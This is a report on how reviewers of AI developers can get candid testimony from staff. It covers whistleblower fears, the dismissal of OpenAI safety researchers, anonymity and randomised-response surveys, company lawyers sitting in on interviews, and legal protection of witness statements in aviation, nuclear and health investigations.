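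Homewood and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues, which found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. At an AI developer, that reward could be a successful launch or a rise in the company's value. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares that she would lose if dismissed. A finding that delayed a launch and cut the company's value by 1% would cost her $20,000, so she probably worries much more about losing her job than about the share price. But the delay would also cost her colleagues money, which gives them a reason to resent her.

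Besides worrying about breach of contract, staff may keep quiet to protect their employer. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review showing that a company knew of a harm and did not respond could help to prove negligence in court. Of the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn about AI, six did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The other two anonymous signatories had already left OpenAI, so they must have feared something other than dismissal, such as a lawsuit or trouble finding another job.

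### Boeing's survey of its certification staff

The FAA delegates part of the certification of new aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing surveyed its employees who did this work in 2016, while it was developing the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the survey results from a whistleblower and included them in its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020). Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

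The survey shows why a company shouldn't treat a small number of complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong, though it doesn't show that pressure caused any particular mistake. Some respondents may have hidden their fear, in which case the true figure was above 29%.

The other 71% did not express this fear, which is a reason to question several people about the same event, preferably people with different managers.

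### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had both taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as the technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

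The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes their posts about the reasons they were given. Korbak wrote that the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang wrote that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email.

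Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also write that the executive had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove her access when she asked. By their account, she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

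OpenAI rejects this account. It says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, one of its research leaders strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

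Constantin writes that, according to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The company suspected a leak of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

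The House Democrats' letter followed on 29 October and asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. It also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply appears to have become public by early December.

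The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has good reason to protect its model designs, but it has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled or how.

### How the dispute can affect colleagues

If OpenAI is right, it may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing secrets or personal matters. Most colleagues would then see only that three people who had raised concerns or worked with outsiders abruptly lost their jobs, just as they would if the researchers were right. Even someone who mostly trusts the company may become more careful. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer punishes candour, and a 50% chance that she would be caught if it does. With $2 million in shares to lose, her overall risk of 5% means an expected loss of $100,000,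 and she gains nothing personally from a full answer.

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". They have an interest in saying so, and nobody appears to have measured the effect. But there is evidence that many AI researchers are not easily silenced. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) explains that the best of them are so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers, and some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

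Contractors and junior test engineers have much less leverage than famous researchers, so open dissent by famous researchers is poor evidence that the people who ran the tests will speak freely to a reviewer. Apollo Research announced its project inside OpenAI less than seven weeks after the dismissals, and the staff it works with are likely to have the dismissals in mind.

Uncertainty about the rules is the easiest part of this problem to fix. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to clearly explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A reviewer should get the company to name the channels staff may use, including one that managers cannot read, before any interviews. Otherwise an interviewee may move to a private chat to protect herself, and the company may later treat that chat as evidence of a leak.

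### Confidentiality, anonymity and follow-up

Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys and reporting systems, private interviews and strong whistleblower protection. They also want managers to explain exactly what staff may tell the reviewer, and suggest paying bonuses for compliance. Bonuses seem risky here because staff who earn money when the company complies have another reason not to mention a violation.

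In a confidential interview, the reviewer knows who is speaking and promises not to tell the company, while in an anonymous survey even the reviewer should not know who gave which answer.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential interview | Detailed accounts that the reviewer can follow up | The company may know who attended and guess who said what |
| Anonymous survey | Finding out how common a fear or practice is | The reviewer usually cannot ask a respondent to explain |
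| Grouped reporting, which publishes only totals for large groups | Publishing results without exposing individuals | Totals can hide a serious problem in one small team |
| Follow-up checks on interviewees | Discouraging and detecting retaliation | The harm may already have happened |

An interview's confidentiality depends on how it is arranged. If a reviewer meets three people and a damaging finding appears a week later, managers will suspect those three. It is safer to interview more people than necessary, schedule the same length of time for everyone and meet away from the team's desks. Interviewees should also be able to speak without a company observer in the room.

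The reviewer follows up with each interviewee after perhaps three, six and twelve months to ask about changes in pay, duties and treatment by colleagues. Comparing departures with the usual rate will reveal only crude retaliation. If 10% of staff leave in a normal year, a reviewer who interviewed 20 people should expect two of them to leave, and five or more would leave by chance about 4% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs to ask why each person left. Anti-retaliation laws may help someone who has already suffered, but follow-up checks may deter managers from retaliating if they know about the checks in advance.

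### Why anonymity is weak in a team of six

Suppose an anonymous survey shows that one member of a team of six thinks a test was inadequate. Their manager might narrow the six down to two by remembering who argued about the test. The manager could also guess wrong and punish someone for a colleague's answer. If all six report pressure from their manager, the result reveals what each of them said.

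Withholding a small team's survey results may not be enough to protect its members' anonymity. If the published results show that 12 of the 46 people in a department felt pressure, and the results for the other teams add up to nine of 40, anyone can work out that three of the six people in the withheld team did. Free-text comments are riskier, because colleagues may recognise a turn of phrase or a detail that only one person knew.

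A reviewer can combine the results from small teams before publishing, and should check that nobody can work out a withheld figure by subtraction. If a finding rests on a detail that would identify someone, the reviewer can look for the same fact in a log and cite the log instead. If neither is possible, the reviewer should tell the interviewee that people will probably be able to identify her, and let her decide whether the reviewer may use the information.

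### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a different kind of protection, which makes each answer ambiguous. In a simple version, the reviewer asks a question such as "Did you leave out anything important in your interview?" and each person privately tosses a coin. They say "yes" on heads, whatever the truth, and answer truthfully on tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession or the result of the coin.

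The reviewer can still estimate how many people left something out. If the true share is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is

*y* = 1/2 + *p*/2, so *p* = 2*y* − 1.

Suppose 58 of 100 people say yes. The estimate is 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16, or 16%. About 50 of the "yes" answers came from people whose coin landed heads, and the other eight came from the roughly 50 people who had to answer truthfully.

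This protection makes the estimate much less precise. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is

2 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anything from zero to about 35%. If people answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be less than 4 points, so randomised response needs about seven times as many people for the same precision. In a team of six the standard error would be around 40 points, which makes the method useless.

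The protection is also incomplete. With these numbers, someone who says yes has about a 28% chance of having left something out, compared with 16% for the group as a whole. Someone who follows the rules and says no has left nothing out.

Randomised response has had mixed results in trials where researchers already knew the truth. Peter van der Heijden and colleagues (2000) questioned people whom the Dutch authorities had identified as having committed welfare fraud. When asked directly in person, 25% admitted it, compared with 43% and 49% under two versions of randomised response. But Felix Wolter and Peter Preisendörfer (2013) found almost no benefit among Germans with criminal convictions: 57.5% admitted a conviction when asked directly, and 59.6% did under randomised response.

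One reason is that people dislike giving an answer that makes them look guilty, even when a coin toss requires it. Leslie John and colleagues (2018) found that randomised response can produce lower estimates than direct questions, and sometimes even negative estimates, which are impossible. A few refusals are enough to cause this. If the true share is 16% but one in ten of the people who toss heads refuse to say yes, the expected share of "yes" answers falls from 58% to 53%, and the estimate falls to 6%. If one in five refuse, the estimate is −4%.

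Randomised response is therefore best for estimating something roughly across a large workforce, such as whether self-censorship is rare or common. Respondents should use their own coins, since a frightened employee has little reason to trust a random number generated on a company laptop. The method also can't reveal what people left out, so the reviewer still needs an interview or a written comment to learn that.

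### Careless and malicious claims

A company may object that anonymity lets people make careless or malicious claims without facing consequences. An employee passed over for promotion could accuse a manager of hiding a test result, and a single person could submit the same complaint five times. The manager would have no way to question the accuser. The reviewer could also exaggerate what anonymous staff had said, and the company would struggle to prove it.

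These are good reasons to restrict how reviewers use anonymous claims, but not to refuse to hear them. A claim that someone deleted a failed run on a certain date is easy to check, whoever made it. If a reviewer spends half a day checking each of 12 such claims and only three are true, six days of work have uncovered three problems. A claim that a manager "doesn't care about safety" is much harder to test, and the reviewer should not publish it on the word of one anonymous person.

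Reviewers can hand out single-use access codes at random, which can prevent repeat responses without recording who responded. If the same code opens a private message thread, the reviewer can ask how the person knows about an event and whether they saw it themselves. A second member of the review team can check the draft report against the original comments for exaggeration. Before publishing an allegation that identifies a manager, the reviewer should give that manager a chance to answer it, without revealing details that would expose the source.

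## Managers and company lawyers in the interview

A company that lets a reviewer interview its staff may ask for a manager or lawyer to sit in. The request can be honest, because an engineer may get a detail wrong or accidentally reveal a trade secret. But the observer works for the company whose safety claims the reviewer is checking, and several regulators have written rules about who may attend.

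### How an observer changes the answers

An engineer might tell a reviewer in private that her manager ignored the crashed test runs, but say only that the team "discussed" them when a company lawyer is present. This can happen even if the lawyer does nothing to intimidate her, because she knows that the company will know exactly what she said and that the reviewer can no longer promise her confidentiality.

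The company also learns what the reviewer is asking about. *Promulgation of Witness / Lawyer Sequestration Rule for OI Investigations*, by the NRC's general counsel (Parler, 1988), gives the example of a worker who tells investigators about faulty welds, or names a colleague who mentioned them. A lawyer who also acts for the company could tell the company, which could then repair the welds or talk to the colleague before the investigators got to them. In three recent cases, the company's lawyer had announced before any interview that he would tell the company everything.

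NRC investigators had the impression that employees were reluctant to reveal anything against their employer's interest in front of its lawyers. The law firm Conner & Wetterhahn, which objected to Parler's draft, pointed out that the NRC had not shown that a lawyer's presence had compromised even one investigation. The objection is fair, though such harm is hard to demonstrate.

Survey researchers have studied the effect of observers more systematically, though on other subjects. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007), a review of earlier studies by Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan, found that people admitted less when a parent was present, while a spouse's presence made little difference overall. This is likely because an observer matters most when he doesn't already know the answer and could punish the speaker for it, as is often the case with a manager. The consultants at Davis-Besse likewise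 saw that people shared more in meetings when senior managers were absent.

Interviewing more people may not make up for the candor lost when a manager or company lawyer sits in. In the earlier example, interviewing 20 members of a 30-person release team gave an 81% chance of hearing a concern that four of the 30 shared. If an observer's presence halved each of those four people's chance of disclosing the concern, from 50% to 25%, the chance of hearing it would fall to 52%. Interviewing all 30 would raise it only to 68%.

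### Who may attend an official interview

| Type of interview | Who may accompany the witness | Position of the employer |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety inspection | A union representative, if the worker asks and it is practicable | No right to attend interviews with ordinary workers; may attend those with managers |
| British workplace safety investigation | One person the witness nominates, and anyone the inspector allows | No right to attend |
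| US nuclear inspection | Inspectors may talk to workers privately | May accompany inspectors during other parts of the inspection |
| US nuclear interview under subpoena | A lawyer the witness chooses | A lawyer who also represents the employer may attend unless there is concrete evidence that this would obstruct the investigation |
| US transport accident interview | One representative the witness chooses, who may be a lawyer | The representative may not argue for the employer |

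The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 authorizes inspectors to question employers, their agents and employees privately. The Act makes no exception for managers, but in practice a company may send a representative or lawyer to a manager's interview, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, can interview ordinary workers without the employer, according to National Law Review's *No. 2 of 10 Things Every Employer Should Know About OSHA* (2024). Under OSHA's manual, inspectors should have the agency's lawyers consider legal action if an employer interferes with a private interview, as J. J. Keller's *Is a company required to let OSHA privately interview an employee* explains. The privacy is for the worker's benefit, so she can give some of it up, and inspectors should make a reasonable effort to include a union representative if she wants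 one (HSI's *Q & A* reproduces the instruction).

*Preparing for an OSHA Interview Under the Current Administration*, by the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, advises companies to consider having a lawyer at every interview and preparation session. The firm expects OSHA to resist, especially if the same lawyer represents both the employer and the employee.

In Britain, section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets an inspector require people to answer questions. The witness may nominate one person to be present and the inspector may admit others, but the employer has no say in either choice. However, the section does not prevent an employee from nominating the company's lawyer, even at a manager's suggestion.

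The US transport rules deal with that possibility by limiting what the representative may do. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) allows the representative to support and advise the witness, but not to add to her testimony or argue for her employer. Investigators may remove anyone who breaks these rules. When an airline association and others asked for the employer and the union each to have a representative present, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) refused. It reasoned that a representative is there to advise the individual, and that several might give her conflicting advice. A company that asks to send its own lawyer will probably be refused because the witness chooses her representative, according to JD Supra's *Preparing for NTSB Investigative Interviews*.

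The employer may still be represented in these interviews. A manufacturer or airline can join an investigation as a party and supply technical staff, who may take part in interviews. Party representatives cannot hold legal positions, and where practicable they should not have been directly involved in the accident. This gives investigators expert help, but if a reviewer copied the arrangement at an AI developer, an engineer would be interviewed in front of her colleagues.

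### The nuclear rule that a court narrowed

eCFR's *Notices, Instructions and Reports to Workers*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, lets NRC inspectors talk privately with workers as much as they consider necessary. The harder question was what to do when the NRC ordered someone to appear and she arrived with her employer's lawyer.

In January 1990, the NRC gave its officials the power to exclude a lawyer who represented "multiple interests" if they had a reasonable basis to believe the lawyer's presence would impair the investigation. Several utilities and an engineering company challenged the rule in court. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg (1991), in *Professional Reactor Operator Society v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, upheld the NRC's power to question witnesses separately but struck down its power to exclude lawyers. Federal law entitles anyone an agency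 compels to appear to bring a lawyer. In a 1976 case about the SEC, the same court had held that an agency needs "concrete evidence" of obstruction before it can exclude a witness's chosen lawyer.

The NRC argued that it needed more freedom than the SEC because a missed nuclear hazard could be far worse than a financial loss. Ginsburg replied that Congress had given witnesses the same right before every agency. She also noted that the NRC had predicted it would have concrete evidence in nearly all cases, which suggested that it had no compelling need for the weaker test.

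The NRC adopted the court's test in December 1992, although all nine people and organisations that commented opposed it. It expected to use the power to exclude lawyers only in "rare and compelling cases" (Federal Register, 1992). The current rule, *Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of counsel in interviews conducted under subpoena* (eCFR), requires an official who excludes a witness's lawyer to give written reasons within five working days. The witness then has five days to appeal, and an appeal suspends the order to appear. She can also go ahead without a lawyer or wait while she finds another.

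A private reviewer doesn't face the same obstacle, because the right the court enforced belongs to people whom an agency compels to appear. In the NRC's view, nobody had a right to bring a lawyer to a voluntary interview. The US board that investigates chemical accidents has a similar rule in the eCFR, which lets the investigator decide whether a voluntary witness may bring a lawyer. A reviewer and a developer can therefore agree in advance to keep company lawyers out, without having to prove that any particular lawyer would cause harm.

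Information can still get out after an interview, even if observers were kept out of the room. Ginsburg interpreted the separation of witnesses as applying only during the interview, so the witness was free to discuss it before and after. Conner & Wetterhahn thought it naive to assume that employees would not tell their company voluntarily. Some will, and a reviewer has no good reason to forbid it. But the company can promise not to ask, which leaves the choice with the employee.

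### Whom the company's lawyer represents

A company lawyer represents the company, even when he sits beside an employee and seems to be on her side. The leading US case on the consequences is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, had discovered that a foreign subsidiary had made questionable payments to government officials. Its lawyers sent questionnaires to managers abroad, then interviewed them and 33 other officers and employees. The tax authorities demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

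A lower court had held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, covered only the senior people who controlled the company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the information a lawyer needs to advise the company. The privilege could therefore also cover what junior employees told the company's lawyers to help them give that advice.

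The attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, which can give it up without the employee's consent. US lawyers therefore usually start interviews with employees by giving an "Upjohn warning", which explains that they represent only the company and that the company may pass on what the employee tells them. If an engineer admits a mistake to a company lawyer, her employer could give her statement to the authorities to show that the fault was hers.

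The Supreme Court also held that the privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. A developer can withhold its lawyers' notes of a conversation with an engineer about crashed test runs, but the engineer can't use the privilege to refuse to tell a reviewer about the crashes.

Sometimes one lawyer represents both the company and the employee. Suppose the engineer says she warned her manager about the crashes, and the manager denies it. The company may benefit if nobody believes her, but she needs to show that she gave the warning. A lawyer for both can't freely advise her to produce the message that proves it, or to ask the authorities for protection. He may also have to tell the company what she tells him.

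Shared representation can be ethical if the lawyer explains the potential conflict and both clients agree. Parler accepted this but argued that it doesn't remove the risk to the investigation. The NRC was concerned about the flow of information, and clients who agree to share a lawyer can still pass on what the investigators asked. Conner & Wetterhahn replied that the conflict was a matter for the lawyer and clients, not the agency. That is a reasonable answer about the engineer's interests, but it doesn't address the reviewer's need to hear from her before the company does.

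### The WilmerHale inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within days. In December, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI published only a short summary, on 8 March 2024. According to it, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because its relationship with him had broken down and it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security. The firm also found that the board was entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it.

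Two months later, Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Her account and the summary may both be accurate, because directors can lose trust in someone over what he tells them about safety without believing that a particular product is dangerous. The interview notes might show how much this loss of trust contributed to the decision, but outsiders have only the summary.

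WilmerHale was advising the committee on OpenAI's leadership, and confidential interviews were sensible for that purpose. But a safety reviewer should not count such an inquiry as staff testimony, because the reviewer didn't choose the witnesses or hear their answers. The reviewer would do better to ask the company whom its lawyers interviewed and then question those people directly about the same events.

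### The Federal Trade Commission's demand for testimony

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel people to testify. On 26 October 2026 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Earlier that month it had subpoenaed documents about safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The 50-page subpoenas also asked for material on safeguards, marketing and privacy. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but gave no details.

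These hearings are much more closed than congressional ones. The New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* describes the FTC's general authority to compel testimony in nonpublic AI investigations. The Federal Trade Commission Act limits attendance to the witness, the witness's lawyer, the officials conducting the examination and a stenographer. A manager or colleague can't sit in, and neither can a lawyer acting only for Anthropic. A company lawyer who also represented the executive could attend, which again raises the problem of shared representation.

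Neither the FTC nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed by early December which executives would testify or who would accompany them. Sharing a lawyer with the company matters less for a chief executive, whose interests usually overlap with the company's, than for an engineer who had objected to a release. Parler's draft made a similar distinction by allowing company lawyers at interviews with the people who control a company, except in extraordinary circumstances.

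### Meeting the company's concerns without an observer

Conner & Wetterhahn, a law firm that represented nuclear companies, wrote that its lawyers had often sped up NRC interviews by explaining technical matters that investigators had misunderstood. A reviewer interviewing an AI developer's staff could easily make similar mistakes, such as confusing two versions of a model or mistaking an abandoned test for a failed one. The firm also argued that a company has to learn about problems quickly to fix them. Commonwealth Edison, a utility, defended its practice of recommending experienced lawyers to its staff and paying for them, arguing that an inexperienced witness might not find a competent one alone.

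These are real needs, but none of them requires a manager or company lawyer in the room. The witness can have her own lawyer, with the same limited role as a representative at an NTSB interview. Parler thought it generally harmless for the company to pay if the employee chose the lawyer and the payment terms did not discourage candour. A developer could pay for independent lawyers from a list that the reviewer has also approved, and its secrecy waiver should let staff speak to them. If 20 interviewees each used three hours of a lawyer's time at $800 an hour, the bill would be $48,000, less than 5% of the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a level 2 audit.

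The witness should check the notes of her own interview for accuracy. The reviewer can also put technical questions to a contact the company keeps on call. If an engineer mentions that a test crashed and an hour later the reviewer asks the contact why, the timing would reveal her as the source. The reviewer should therefore save up the questions from several interviews and mix in others that no interviewee prompted.

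The company can protect its secrets by checking what the reviewer intends to publish. Letting the company read the full interview notes, even with names removed, would do most of the same harm as having an observer in the interview. The reviewer could instead extract the technical passages, remove names and combine several interviews, then show the result to a security specialist outside the team's management. The specialist could mark secrets for deletion and explain each one, but would not be allowed to dispute opinions or soften criticism.

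If an engineer describes a fault that could cause serious harm before the review ends, the reviewer should tell the company at once, without naming her if possible. The company may then fix the fault and prepare its staff for questions about it. That risk to the evidence is acceptable when the danger is urgent, and the reviewer can reduce it by first saving the relevant logs and quickly interviewing anyone else who saw the fault.

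Executives can reasonably bring a company lawyer when they speak for the company, but the reviewer should interview the engineers first, before that lawyer hears the questions. If the company insists on observing the engineers' interviews, the reviewer should publish that fact and give little weight to a lack of complaints.

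## Legal protection for what witnesses say to investigators

Even if no company lawyer attends an interview, others may demand the notes later. If the model goes on to harm people, their lawyers, a prosecutor or a newspaper may want to know what the engineer told the reviewer about the crashed test runs. Official accident investigators can often offer a witness safety privilege, a legal rule that keeps statements made to safety investigators from being used in court or for discipline, or released to the public. Society gives up some evidence it could use to blame people so that investigators can learn more about how to prevent the next accident. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, warns in a presentation in the online library SKYbrary that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if others use the records for purposes unrelated to safety.

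### Four separate protections

A promise to keep an engineer's statement "confidential" can mean several things. Protection from public release keeps the statement from journalists and competitors, but a judge may still be able to demand it. Protection from use in court stops a litigant from relying on the statement, even if it is public. Protection from discipline stops her employer from using it to dismiss or demote her. Protection from prosecution stops the state from using it as evidence against her, though prosecutors can usually still charge her on other evidence.

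Allan McDonald had no legal protection for what he told the Rogers Commission about Thiokol's objections to launching Challenger. Thiokol, his employer, demoted him afterwards and reinstated him only under pressure from Congress. A rule keeping his testimony out of lawsuits would not have helped him, because Thiokol did not need a lawsuit to demote him.

### The aviation rule and its balancing test

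Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes blame and liability. ICAO's *Text of Amendment 11 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* contains an older version of the annex's rule on records. Under that version, a state could not release witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation unless its judicial authorities decided that disclosure mattered more than the harm it might do to that investigation or any future one. ICAO has since revised the wording, and each state now designates the authority that makes this decision.

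Under this balancing test, the decision-maker must weigh the need for evidence in one case against the risk that witnesses to future accidents will stay silent. The need for evidence can be quite specific, but the decision-maker can only guess at the effect on future witnesses.

Annex 13 binds states, so a witness can rely on it only as far as her own country has written it into law. ICAO's auditors check whether a country's main legislation protects cockpit voice and image recordings, which the same part of the annex covers. According to the slides on SKYbrary, worldwide implementation on that point was only 48.91% in October 2020.

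The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) applies directly in Europe. It protects witness statements, investigators' notes and records that reveal who gave evidence, and includes a similar balancing test. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU. The UK Government's *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018) extends the duty to protect these records to people who receive them from an inspector. The equivalent rule for ships, the European Union's *Article 9 Confidentiality*, allows disclosure only for an "overriding public interest".

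The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which covers the reporting of aviation safety problems, bars employers from penalising staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

### National models

Canada's transport investigation statute makes witness statements privileged and forbids using them against the speaker in legal or other proceedings, except in prosecutions for offences such as perjury. A court or coroner may read a statement in private and order its release if the needs of justice outweigh the privilege.

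Under Australia's Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003, investigators can make people answer questions even if the answers incriminate them. In exchange, neither the answers nor any evidence found because of them is admissible against that person in civil or criminal proceedings. Employers often receive a draft report for comment, but they are not allowed to discipline staff because of what it contains.

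England extended the idea to hospitals. The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body and made it an offence to disclose the body's protected material without authority. Anyone who wants the material for a court case generally has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and patient safety. In 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, a regulator that can prosecute hospitals. Staff may find it harder to trust that their statements will stay protected if investigators work for that regulator.

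American judges developed the protection for military crash investigations through case law. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court protected confidential statements to Air Force crash investigators and the investigators' own deliberations, but not mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. The Supreme Court relied on that case in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). Captain Richard Hoover, who was badly injured when he ejected from a fighter in 1973, had sued the companies that made his ejection equipment. The companies filed a freedom of information request for what he and the airman who maintained his parachute equipment had told investigators. The Court ruled against the companies, reasoning that they should not be able to use an information request to get material they could not obtain in a lawsuit.

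The Air Force had run two investigations of Hoover's accident. In one, investigators took confidential, unsworn statements to help prevent further accidents. In the other, they took sworn testimony for use in lawsuits and disciplinary action, and the Air Force released the full record of that investigation. The companies could therefore still obtain evidence, though witnesses may not have given the same account in both.

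The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, offers witnesses much less secrecy. It routinely publishes interview transcripts or summaries in a public file on the accident, so a mechanic's admission of a mistake may soon be online. Federal law bars litigants from using the board's reports in suits for damages, but the board's own rules let them use its investigators' factual reports, so the protection mostly covers the board's conclusions.

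| Model | Public release of statements | Use in court | Employer discipline | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 and the EU air accident regulation | Only after a balancing test | Only after a balancing test | Not a permitted use without a balancing test | Only after a balancing test |
| Canada | Privileged | A court may order release, but not for use against the speaker | No use against the speaker in "other proceedings" | No use against the speaker, except for perjury and similar offences |
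| Australia | Restricted | Compelled answers inadmissible against the speaker | No discipline based on a draft report | Compelled answers inadmissible against the speaker |
| England's health investigator | An offence without authority | High Court must approve | Reports generally inadmissible in employment tribunals | High Court must usually approve |
| US military | Withheld | Privileged in civil cases | The safety investigation is kept apart from discipline | The safety investigation is kept apart from prosecution |
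| NTSB | Usually published | Only the board's own reports are barred, in damages suits | No specific protection | No specific protection |

### Congress and the Columbia interviews

After Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators promised witnesses confidentiality under rules that NASA had borrowed from the military. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had its charter rewritten within weeks so that it could publish its findings independently, except for details of the crew's deaths and privileged witness statements. On 8 April its chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, said that confidential testimony would never become public. Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003) quotes him as adding that if a witness revealed that people had not felt free to speak at a meeting, "we will corroborate that, which will see the light of day".

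The secrecy drew objections almost at once. Secrecy News' *Shuttle Accident Board Erodes Open Meeting Law* (2003) reported that all five of the board's non-governmental members had become NASA employees. This put them on the payroll of the agency they were investigating and freed the board from a law that would have required it to meet publicly, justify any closed session and keep transcripts that would later become public.

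Members of Congress wanted the interviews for a different reason: to oversee NASA. Gehman first told senior members of the House Science Committee that the board would share information from the confidential testimony, then wrote that they could not see the testimony. Representative Bart Gordon publicly demanded access to everything, including the privileged material from about 200 interviews, according to SpaceNews.

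SpaceNews' *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board* (2003) reproduces two letters that set out the arguments. In the first, dated 12 June, Gehman wrote that investigators had promised witnesses that their voluntary, unsworn statements would not be released to the public. He argued that breaking that promise would have a "chilling effect" on witnesses to future accidents. He also wrote that courts had long protected military safety statements. This argument was weaker because he attributed that protection mainly to national security and conceded that NASA's work was not directly related to it.

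The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, and its senior Democrat, Ralph Hall, answered the next day that military practice, exemptions from freedom of information law and privileges in civil lawsuits could not keep information from a congressional committee. In their view, only executive privilege, the president's power to withhold certain information, could do so, and they saw little ground for invoking it here.

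They nevertheless accepted a compromise that Gehman had offered to both the House and the Senate. On each committee, the chairman and the senior minority member could read the full statements, and each could choose up to four staff members to read them and allow other members to do so. If a member wanted to read a statement elsewhere, a representative of the board would bring a printed copy and stay until the member had finished. Readers could take handwritten notes but not pass them on, and nobody could publish anything that would identify a witness. Boehlert and Hall called it a "one-time agreement" and reserved the right to subpoena witnesses and documents.

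The board had promised only that the public would not see the statements, and it kept that promise. But at least 20 people in Congress, including politicians who controlled NASA's budget, could read them with names attached. A technician who heard the word "confidential" in February may not have expected that. Investigators should therefore tell witnesses who may read their statements, as well as who may not.

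### The police and the Shoreham pilot

On 22 August 2015, a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a busy road during an air show at Shoreham, in southern England, killing eleven men. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch interviewed him, obtained film from cameras in the cockpit and commissioned tests. Sussex Police, who were considering a manslaughter charge, asked the High Court to order the release of all three kinds of evidence under the balancing test in the European regulation.

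In September 2016 the court ordered the release of the film and refused the rest. The cameras had been running for private purposes, so releasing the film was unlikely to discourage anyone from talking to investigators. Releasing Hill's statements would have discouraged people, and it would also have been unfair, because investigators could make him answer questions, whereas a suspect may stay silent when the police ask. The court did not release the tests because the police could commission their own.

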